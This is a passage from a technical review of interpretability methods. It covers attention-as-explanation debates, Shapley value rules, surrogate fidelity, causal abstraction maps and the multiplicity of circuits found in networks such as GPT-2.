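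The shuffling result is more damaging. If a heatmap means that the network's output was low because attention fell on "waste", the output should rise when attention falls on other words. For that review, it hardly rose.

### Training whole rival models

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to how Jain and Wallace had searched for new attention weights. The search chose weights separately for each text and bypassed the part of the network that calculates attention. Nobody had shown that any trained network would produce those weights, and Jain and Wallace had conceded that the network's attention mechanism might be unlikely to do so.

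Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete rival networks to match the original network's predictions while using different attention weights. The table compares the original networks, the best rivals whose attention weights differed from the originals' by at least 0.4, and networks that had to give every word equal attention. The scores are F1, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

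| Data set | Learned attention | Equal attention | Rival network | Divergence of rival's attention (maximum 0.69) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes notes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.409 |
| Anemia notes | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.481 |
| Movie review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.514 |
| IMDb reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.405 |

When the objective rewarded only matching predictions, the divergence in attention stayed below 0.1. Rewarding different attention more strongly on IMDb raised the divergence to 0.615 with an F1 of 0.905, so a trained network can make equally accurate predictions with very different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede this, but they also find that searching for alternative attention weights separately for each text makes it look much easier than it is.

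Equal attention was a useful check on Jain and Wallace's experiments. It lowered F1 by less than 0.01 on two sets of news articles they had used, and Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both from their later tests, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". When Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the original network with eight random seeds, attention for patients without diabetes already varied widely between seeds, which makes the large divergences that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less surprising.

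Another test used each network's attention weights as fixed weights in a simpler network that processes every word separately. On IMDb, the simpler network had an F1 of 0.905 with the original attention, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the rival's attention. The rival's weights also did badly on diabetes and on the review sentences, but on anemia they did as well as the original's. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary training puts attention on useful words and that the rivals are not equally good alternatives.

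The test supports the first conclusion, but weights that are useless to another model can still correctly describe the model they came from. The IMDb rival does compute its predictions by averaging hidden vectors with those odd weights. Presumably its BiLSTM has moved the relevant information into the vectors of other words.

For the same reason, a rival network doesn't prove that attention misdescribes the original one. The one-split tree and a regression with the same predictions had different instance weights, and both sets were right. But because rivals exist, attention can't be read as a fact about the task, such as which words make a review negative. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) adds that we can't tell from a large divergence whether a rival provides a second reasonable explanation or a perverse one unless we already know which explanations are reasonable.

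The result may also depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train rival models for question answering and sentence inference but could not get their attention to diverge. Choosing one answer among many words constrains the weights more than a yes-or-no label does, which could explain the failure, but the training method may instead have been too weak.

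### Texts longer than an attention head's vectors

The dispute so far was about weights that leave the final output nearly unchanged. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) asked whether other weights could leave everything exactly unchanged. Each layer of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, has several attention heads, each with its own weights and its own short vectors to average.

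They argue by counting dimensions. Suppose a text has n tokens (words or pieces of words) and the head's vectors have d numbers each. The head's output at each position is a weighted average of n vectors, so keeping that output fixed puts only d equations on the n weights. At least n − d independent changes to the weights leave the output the same, or n − d − 1 if the weights must still sum to one. In BERT, the language model they studied, d is 64, so with a text of 512 tokens at least 447 independent changes have no effect on the head's output or on anything the model computes from it. The weights must also stay positive, and a small enough change in any of these directions keeps them positive because the function that produces them never returns zero.

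For example, an attention head might average the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0) from four tokens. Equal weights of 0.25 give (0.5, 0.5), and so do weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Here n = 4 and d = 2, so n − d − 1 = 1. The weights can change along only one direction, (1, 1, −1, −1), without changing the average.

Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. They call what remains effective attention, which in this example is (1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 0) for both sets of weights. For BERT, raw and effective attention are the same on texts shorter than 64 tokens and correlate less as texts get longer. In the middle layers, raw attention peaks at the marker that separates sentences, but effective attention does not. Similarly, the fourth token in the example has a zero vector, so it contributes nothing to the output however much weight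 it gets.

Effective attention is useful for spotting attention weight that doesn't affect the output. But like other smallest-norm solutions, it can misstate how the output would respond to a change in one of the vectors. If the head actually used the weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, a small change in the third vector would change the output by one tenth of that amount, while effective attention would imply one third.

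If the raw attention weights are held fixed while the vectors change, they are the only coefficients that give the correct average for every possible set of vectors, just as only one set of instance weights works for every set of targets. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) restricts the alternatives in a different way, by counting only weights that the head could have calculated itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly objected to weights detached from the network.

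Attention weights correctly and uniquely describe one step of the computation, but people read them as describing the effect of each word. Changing a word changes its own vector, the vectors at other positions and the attention weights themselves, in every layer, so holding the weights fixed leaves out much of the word's effect.

### Attention checked against interventions

Since 2025, researchers have largely moved from inspecting attention weights to changing part of the network and measuring the result. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) concludes that raw attention weights are not sufficient evidence of causal importance.

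In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), attention weights correctly showed that prime positions matter, but not which ones. The paper examines a network trained on a number-theory problem, whose inputs are numbers at positions 1, 2, 3 and so on. Attention is concentrated on early prime positions, chiefly 11 and 13. The study also used activation patching, which replaces an internal value with one from another input and measures how far the output moves. Position 31 had the largest effect, although its attention weight was below 0.01 in the head that the study reports, and position 11 was not in the top ten.

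The weights that some networks use to mix the outputs of earlier layers can mislead in the same way. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) compared these weights with how much removing each source hurt the network's predictions. In one type of layer, removing the source with 60% of the weight lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.25, while removing the original word vectors, which had less than half as much weight, lowered it by 6.38.

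Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, directly increased the attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation in four small language models, by 16–24% where they measured it. Two models did not improve. A third did better at short distances and worse at longer ones, and the fourth, run with only two random seeds, got worse. Inserting commas at clause boundaries disturbed predictions less than inserting random words. Dangal and Shakya infer that these tokens matter through the information in their hidden vectors rather than through the attention they receive. They confirmed the increase in attention only over a distance of five tokens, so the null results at longer distances are less certain.

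They also argue that the rate at which attention falls with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts, but their main comparison doesn't support this. Attention falls more slowly in OPT-1.3B than in LLaMA-1B, and at 80 tokens OPT-1.3B ranked the correct name first in 84% of trials, compared with 58.5% for LLaMA-1B. This is the result we would expect if the rate did predict retrieval, though two models are too few to settle the question.

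Attention does contain usable information about influence. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) learned a coefficient for each attention head from experiments in which they hid random parts of a text from the model. They used 2,000 texts, with 32 experiments on each. To score a passage in a new text, they multiplied its attention weight in each head by that head's coefficient and added the results. These scores predicted the effect of hiding passages about as well as methods that run dozens of new experiments on every text, and computing them took less than half as long as running the model once. Averaging attention over all heads worked poorly, especially on the model Phi-3.5-mini.

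The success depends on the coefficients, which are learned from interventions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested their scores on the same kind of deletion they used for training, so the results support claims about the effect of deleting text rather than about what each attention head does.

Some applied work still starts from attention but adds a check. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) predicts which laws apply to a court case and presents the sentences with the most attention as an explanation. It then removes those sentences to see whether the prediction changes.

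### Feature scores that must sum to the output

Feature scores usually have to sum to the prediction minus the average prediction. Like reconstruction, this requirement is a single equation. If two scores must sum to 22.5, they could be 0 and 22.5, 11.25 and 11.25, or 100 and −77.5.

SHAP and related methods choose among these with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The features are the players. The rule adds them one at a time, records how much each one changes the value, and averages over every possible order. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) restates the theorem behind its popularity, which is that only one division satisfies four axioms:

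- The scores sum to the total.
- A player who never changes the value gets zero.
- Interchangeable players get equal scores.
- When two games are added together, each player's scores add too.

The last axiom works much like the requirement that instance weights hold for every target vector. Any game is a weighted sum of simple games, each of which has value 1 if all the members of some group are present and 0 otherwise. The first three axioms force an equal split within the group in each simple game, and the last axiom extends these splits to weighted sums of simple games, and so to every game.

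But the theorem takes the value of every group of features as given, and a model doesn't supply those values because it needs all its inputs to make a prediction. Someone has to choose a rule for what it would predict from only some of them. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares the two main rules. The conditional rule averages the model's outputs over cases that share the known values. The marginal rule keeps the known values and fills in the rest from the data as a whole, ignoring any correlation with the known ones.

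Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give an example in which the rules produce different scores. A model has two inputs, x and y, and outputs y², so it ignores x. In the data, x is almost always 1, and y is 1 or 2 equally often. The one exception has x = 5 and y = 5, and it is so rare that it barely affects the average output of 2.5. The model outputs 25 for that case.

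| | Conditional rule | Marginal rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value with nothing known | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Value with only x known | 25 | 2.5 |
| Value with only y known | 25 | 25 |
| Value with both known | 25 | 25 |
| Score for x | 11.25 | 0 |
| Score for y | 11.25 | 22.5 |

Under the conditional rule, knowing that x is 5 identifies the case and therefore reveals y. Adding x first changes the value by 22.5 and adding it second changes nothing, so its score is the average, 11.25. Under the marginal rule, x never changes the value, so its score is 0. Both columns satisfy all four axioms because the axioms apply to the game, not the model. In the conditional game, x gets a score because it reveals y, even though the model ignores x.

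A third rule replaces unknown features with their values in a fixed baseline case. The score for y is 24 with a baseline of (1, 1) and 21 with a baseline of (1, 2). Sundararajan and Najmi prefer this rule and prove a uniqueness theorem for it, but the user still has to choose the baseline.

They also found problems with the conditional rule on real data. A linear model of diabetes progression used only three of ten features, yet the rule gave the other seven nonzero scores. If each feature value in a case is unique in the data, all the features get equal scores, whatever the model does.

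The conditional rule has a more basic limit for faithfulness because it uses only the model's outputs on inputs that occur in the data. Consider a second model that outputs 25 whenever x is 5 and y² otherwise. It agrees with the first model on every case in the data, so its conditional scores are also 11.25 and 11.25. The marginal scores are 0 and 22.5 for the first model but 11.25 and 11.25 for the second, correctly reflecting that the second model uses x. The marginal rule detects this difference only by running the models on combinations that never occur, such as x = 5 and y = 1. Critics of the marginal rule object to this because a model's behavior on impossible inputs may not interest anyone.

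Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They ranked loan applicants' features by each kind of score, then reset the features to their averages one by one in that order. Using the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. This was bound to happen because their model's log-odds of default are a linear function of the features. A feature's marginal score is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how far the log-odds move when that feature is reset.

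The conditional rule did better at finding genes that affect a drug response. The response was simulated from 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted with a lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional rule also gives credit to the dropped genes, so it recovered more of the true 40. That is a good reason to use conditional scores in biology, but the test measures how well the scores describe the data, and a gene that the lasso dropped does not affect its predictions.

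The difference matters to anyone checking a model for discrimination. Chen and colleagues suggest that a conditional score on an excluded attribute, such as race, could reveal that the model relies on it indirectly through correlated features. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that the same score could lead people to believe the model uses the attribute itself. Researchers haven't settled on one rule. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values* describes the conditional rule as standard, while *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial.

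### What coefficients, axioms and interventions leave undecided

An analyst who reads off the model's own coefficients doesn't have to choose among solutions. In a boosted tree, those coefficients multiply the training targets that the explanation is about, but in a transformer they multiply vectors that already mix many words, so they don't determine how much each word matters. Even a whole head's contribution can be hard to isolate. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) proves that once a layer has added its heads' outputs together, no linear operation on the sum can recover one head's contribution, so an analyst has to record the outputs before they are added.

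Axioms are most useful when several features act together and someone has to divide their joint effect. For the review containing both "awful" and "waste", the Shapley value gives each word half the credit if missing words are just left out of the review. But axioms don't determine how to treat absent features, and people can reasonably reject an axiom. Chen and colleagues reject one for the gene search, where they want to credit features that the model doesn't use.

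Interventions can prove an explanation wrong, which neither of the other remedies can do alone. They don't show how to divide a joint effect among its causes. For example, deleting "awful" alone has no effect, but deleting both words changes the label. Interventions also depend on what the experimenter changes and how, since shuffling attention, deleting words and patching internal values each test a different claim.

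The measured effect of switching off an attention head can also depend on where in the layer it is done. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two ways of switching off a single head in a model with 144 of them. A common shortcut sets some of the layer's output to zero after the layer has mixed its heads, so it doesn't remove any one head. The correct version sets the head's output to zero before the mixing. On a copying task, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. With the correct version, the top five heads had larger effects than randomly chosen heads, including on new data. But the study couldn't firmly establish that those heads were specific to copying, so even a well-controlled intervention can show that a head matters without showing what it does.

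## Surrogate models and circuit explanations that match only outputs

Explanations that try to show what a network does, and not only which of its parts matter, usually replace the network with something simpler. The replacement can be a surrogate model, fitted to imitate the network's outputs, or a circuit, a small part of the network that can do a task on its own. Researchers usually test either one first by checking whether its outputs match the network's.

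### What a surrogate's fidelity measures

Fidelity is the agreement between a surrogate's outputs and the model's. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measures it for neural networks that predict a number. The surrogate is the linear model whose predictions come closest to the network's, and

fidelity = 1 − (mean squared gap between network and surrogate) / (variance of the network's predictions)

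A fidelity of 1 means the surrogate reproduces all of the network's predictions, and 0 means it does no better than repeating their average. TREX chooses its surrogate for boosted trees in a similar way.

A surrogate can approximate a model's predictions and still weight the training examples differently. The one-split tree predicts 15, 15, 35 and 35, and the straight line that fits those predictions best gives 13, 21, 29 and 37, for a fidelity of 0.80. If we trace the line's prediction at x = 3 back through the tree to the training targets, the weights are (0.15, 0.15, 0.35, 0.35). Explaining the tree with this surrogate would therefore put 30% of the weight on the first two examples, which have none in the tree's own prediction. Even a surrogate with perfect fidelity can have this problem, since the one-feature regression matches the tree at every input but has different weights.

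Eshbaugh asks whether a high-fidelity surrogate captures what makes a network accurate. For each data set, Eshbaugh compares the network and its surrogate with a baseline, a linear regression fitted directly to the true targets. The last three columns give each model's R² for those targets, which is the share of their variation that the model predicts.

| Data | Fidelity | Baseline | Network | Surrogate |
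| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic curve | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The synthetic curve is x·sin(x) plus noise, for x between −4 and 4. It is symmetrical about zero, so the best straight line is flat and captures none of the curve's variation. On the insurance data, the surrogate accounts for 92% of the variation in the network's predictions, yet it predicts actual costs worse than the baseline does.

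No linear surrogate can beat the baseline on the data they were both fitted to, because least squares finds the linear model with the smallest squared error. The informative part of the result is therefore how much worse the surrogate does. Whatever makes the network better than a linear model is in the 8% that the surrogate misses.

Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only homes in the middle 80% by income, and tested it on the rest. The errors in the table are root-mean-square errors.

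| Homes | Fidelity | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest 10% by income | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity is about the same in the middle and at the top, but the surrogate is much less accurate than the network in the middle and more accurate at the top. At the bottom, fidelity is less than half as high, yet the surrogate loses less accuracy relative to the network than it does in the middle.

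These results don't show that the surrogates describe the networks badly, because a surrogate that copied all of a network's mistakes would be inaccurate and perfectly faithful. But a linear surrogate with 92% fidelity wouldn't explain why the network predicts insurance costs better than a linear regression does.

### Matching the steps as well as the outputs

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out the algorithms inside neural networks. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that it should aim for more than behavioral faithfulness, meaning agreement on outputs. An explanation meets their stricter standard, explanatory faithfulness, to the extent that its intermediate values at each layer also match the network's. The one-feature regression is behaviorally faithful to the tree but not explanatorily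 faithful, because it multiplies a feature by a coefficient, whereas the tree looks up the average for a leaf.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the thing to be matched the ur-explanation, an idealized account of the network's behavior in terms of the structures it has learned. They argue that it is well defined and unique. The argument adapts a famous defense of scientific realism, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't roughly true. They apply it twice:

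1. A network that predicts new cases well would be a miracle if its internal representations didn't roughly correspond to real features of the world. So the network contains a real structure to find.
2. Suppose a researcher's explanation successfully predicts the network's internal values at every layer, and those values behave as representations should when someone intervenes on them. It would be a miracle if the explanation weren't close to that structure.

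If we accept both steps, a successful explanation is probably roughly true, but it may not be unique, because two different explanations could both succeed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) give the example of classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations assume different basic entities but make identical predictions.

Matching every layer doesn't make an explanation good either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that every network has a trivial explanation, a complete record of its calculation for a given input. The record matches every layer perfectly and clarifies nothing. They also accept that the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts and goals.

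A useful explanation therefore has to be shorter than the record and use different terms. For example, it might use "these two shapes are the same" where the network has only a list of numbers. Someone has to map the numbers to those terms, and the explanation's value depends heavily on how freely they can choose the mapping.

### Testing an algorithm by swapping internal states

The theory of causal abstraction makes this map explicit. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use the theory to define what it takes for a physical system to carry out an algorithm. A researcher proposes an algorithm, matches each of its variables to part of the network's internal state, and checks whether intervening on a variable has the same effect as intervening on the matching part.

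Their main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The task is to say whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for the second, and it compares the two.

Suppose the input is circle, circle, star, moon. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is no. The researcher then runs the algorithm on a second input whose first pair doesn't match, and copies the algorithm's first variable from that run into the original one. Both pairs now count as non-matching, so the answer becomes yes. The researcher makes the same swap in the network, copying the part of its hidden layer that supposedly holds the first variable. If the network's answer also changes to yes, the algorithm passes this test. Interchange intervention accuracy,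 or swap accuracy for short, is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

Networks rarely store a variable in its own set of neurons. In a network trained on this task, researchers found no direct match between neurons and variables until they rotated the hidden layer. Rotation describes the same internal state in new coordinates, each a weighted sum of neuron activations. A computer search adjusts the rotation to make as many swaps succeed as possible.

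Geiger and colleagues also give an example of what a looser map allows. In their example, a machine has two internal variables. d_1 records whether the first pair matches, and d_2 is the final answer, which the machine calculates from all four objects in a single step. The machine never calculates whether the second pair matches, but that pair matches exactly when d_1 and d_2 are equal, so a map can define the missing variable as "d_1 equals d_2". Under that map, the machine carries out the two-step algorithm, but changing one of the algorithm's variables now means replacing some of the machine's wiring instead of just setting a stored value.

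According to Geiger and colleagues, whether the machine really carries out the algorithm depends on which maps we allow. They trace this problem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical object carries out almost any computation if the rules are loose enough.

### Maps that match any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a version of this for neural networks. If the map can be any invertible function of each layer, then every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it, with perfect swap accuracy. The proof needs five assumptions:

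- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite, as texts do.
- Different inputs always produce different internal states, at every layer.
- At every layer, there are internal states that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer for every input.

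The proof constructs the map. Because each internal state comes from only one input, the map can recover that input, run the proposed algorithm on it, and store the algorithm's variables in separate coordinates. A swap then usually creates a combination of coordinates that no input produces, so the map can assign that combination an internal state that leads to whatever answer the algorithm requires. The map therefore runs the algorithm itself, whether or not the network runs anything like it.

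Sutter and colleagues then tested whether a computer search can find such maps. On the task with two pairs, the type of map affected where the network appeared to keep its variables. Rotations matched the two-step algorithm much less well in the network's third layer than in earlier ones, while flexible nonlinear maps matched it nearly perfectly in every layer. The most flexible map achieved over 80% swap accuracy even on untrained networks with random parameters.

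They repeated the experiment with Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Ann and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to", where the answer is Ann. Only models with at least 160 million parameters learned to do this. Yet nonlinear maps matched an algorithm for the task to untrained models of every size with 100% swap accuracy. Untrained models don't give the right answers, which violates the fifth assumption, so the problem evidently also occurs where the theorem doesn't apply.

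Two results were less extreme. A third algorithm for the pairs task, which starts by copying the first object, had a swap accuracy of only about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to maps that weren't flexible enough. Swap accuracy was also low when they tested a map for the sentence task on names it had not been fitted to. They conclude that generalization should be central to such tests, and Geiger and colleagues also look to generalization and prediction for a way to choose among maps. But the new cases have to differ enough from those used to fit the map, because the 100% figure already came from sentences that the search hadn't used.

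### Why more swaps don't solve the problem

A map that can be chosen freely creates the same difficulty as weights that can be chosen freely. Requiring the same N weights to work for every target vector removes this difficulty, because the weights can't be adjusted to fit each new one.

A rotation is limited in a similar way. Rotating a layer of 16 neurons involves only 120 free parameters, so a rotation that passes many thousands of varied swaps is unlikely to have done so by chance. An unrestricted map can handle each internal state separately, so each new swap adds more freedom to fit the result. Intervening inside the network does not prevent this, because the map determines how each intervention is interpreted.

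The parallel with weights is therefore exact for a single prediction but does not extend to the remedy. Testing more swaps exposes a false map only if someone first restricts the map, or commits to it before choosing new, unfamiliar inputs.

Restricting maps to rotations assumes that networks store information linearly, but small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences are known not to. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in a large pretrained language model where an intervention had confirmed that a variable was represented nonlinearly. Linear maps can also have the original problem. Sutter and colleagues found that swap accuracy with linear maps was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that part of the ability came from the map.

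Work from 2026 has tightened the conditions, but more than one explanation can still meet them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a network's representations using linear maps that can't amplify their inputs, and notes that several maps can still connect the same network to the same algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement under interventions doesn't determine where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is located.

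### Many circuits for one behavior

A network can contain many circuits that each do the same task, so a circuit may still need a map even though it is an actual part of the network. Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 gave the right answer every time. On average, the neurons in each of these 85 circuits could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways.

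They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched them. Both algorithms passed every swap, and the search found 159 perfect matches in total.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers alone.

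XOR is easy to reproduce because, apart from added noise, it has only four possible inputs. Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, although the number did not clearly keep falling after four gates. Requiring instance weights to reproduce several outputs similarly reduces the number of solutions, but it too leaves many.

Counts like these don't show how much the explanations differ, because two circuits count as different even if one just has an extra connection. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for circuits that overlapped as little as possible. They used GPT-2 and the same kind of sentence task, in which the model has to prefer the right name to the wrong one. After finding one circuit, they penalized the next search for reusing its connections.

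This produced two circuits that were each 100% accurate with the rest of the network set to zero. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two circuits. On eight other tasks, two accurate circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%.

Chen and colleagues exaggerate slightly when they describe such overlaps as close to chance. Two random selections of those sizes from GPT-2's roughly 32,500 connections would share about 46, and the circuits share twice that many, despite the penalty. Likewise, 20 circuits for the sentence task had only 11 connections in common, but 20 random selections would almost certainly have none.

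Those 11 connections alone do the task with over 90% accuracy, and three of them are enough for 86.7%. Removing any one of the three from the complete model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues prohibited all three, their search found good circuits only after they split the task into its two sentence patterns and searched for a separate circuit for each. The circuits are therefore related, even though no single connection is indispensable.

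Many circuits pass the test because GPT-2 adds up contributions from its many parts, and the test checks only whether the right name scores higher than the wrong one. Choosing which contributions to keep is like giving each one a weight of zero or one. Chen and colleagues prove that, if the contributions combine roughly linearly, many quite different subsets have nearly the same total.

A stricter test also helps here. With another search method, Chen and colleagues required circuits to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word, and the lowest overlap between any two circuits rose from 6% to 34%. They suspect that the extra shared connections serve GPT-2's general output rather than the task. If so, that is a drawback for someone studying the task, but someone explaining GPT-2 itself has good reason to prefer the stricter test.

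Other studies disagree about how much the differences between circuits matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds different circuits for the same task in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits are functionally interchangeable, so their different wiring may not reflect different ways of doing the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which one circuit that matches the model well combines several mechanisms, each handling different examples. The paper proposes grouping examples by how the model processes them and finding a circuit for each group.

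The size of a circuit's components also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined five language models and found that circuits made of large components, such as all the neurons in a layer, were consistent across examples but largely the same for different tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied too much between examples to describe the task in general.

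*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. That fits the explanation in terms of sums if low-confidence outputs can change easily and many subsets qualify as circuits for them. The study also compared disabling neurons by setting their values to zero with disabling them by substituting values from other inputs. The two methods disagreed completely about whether the same neurons were necessary, so a claim that a neuron is necessary means little unless it states the method.

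### Accepting more than one explanation

If a network contains several routes to the same answer, insisting on one explanation would be a mistake. GPT-2 may have many circuits that are each sufficient for a given sentence, just as a review can contain two words that are each enough for a negative label. Chen and colleagues argue that the circuits people find are still meaningful, as long as nobody presents one of them as the only mechanism.

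Méloux and colleagues set out a pragmatic version of this position, in which explanations are judged by whether they help people predict or control the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the right level of detail depends on the purpose, although they defend a unique ur-explanation. A rough account may be enough to steer a model, but a safety guarantee needs a much more precise one.

One small circuit is enough to prove that GPT-2's sentence task doesn't need the whole network. Removing the ability would also require knowing about the alternatives, since cutting any one of the three central connections has almost no effect. Someone comparing GPT-2 with another model might care only about the algorithm, not which connections carry it out.

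Several explanations can be acceptable only if they don't contradict each other. If two circuit explanations predict different results for the same intervention, at least one is wrong, and the experiment will show which. The map that Sutter and colleagues tested fails even the pragmatic standard, because it couldn't predict what the model would do with new names.
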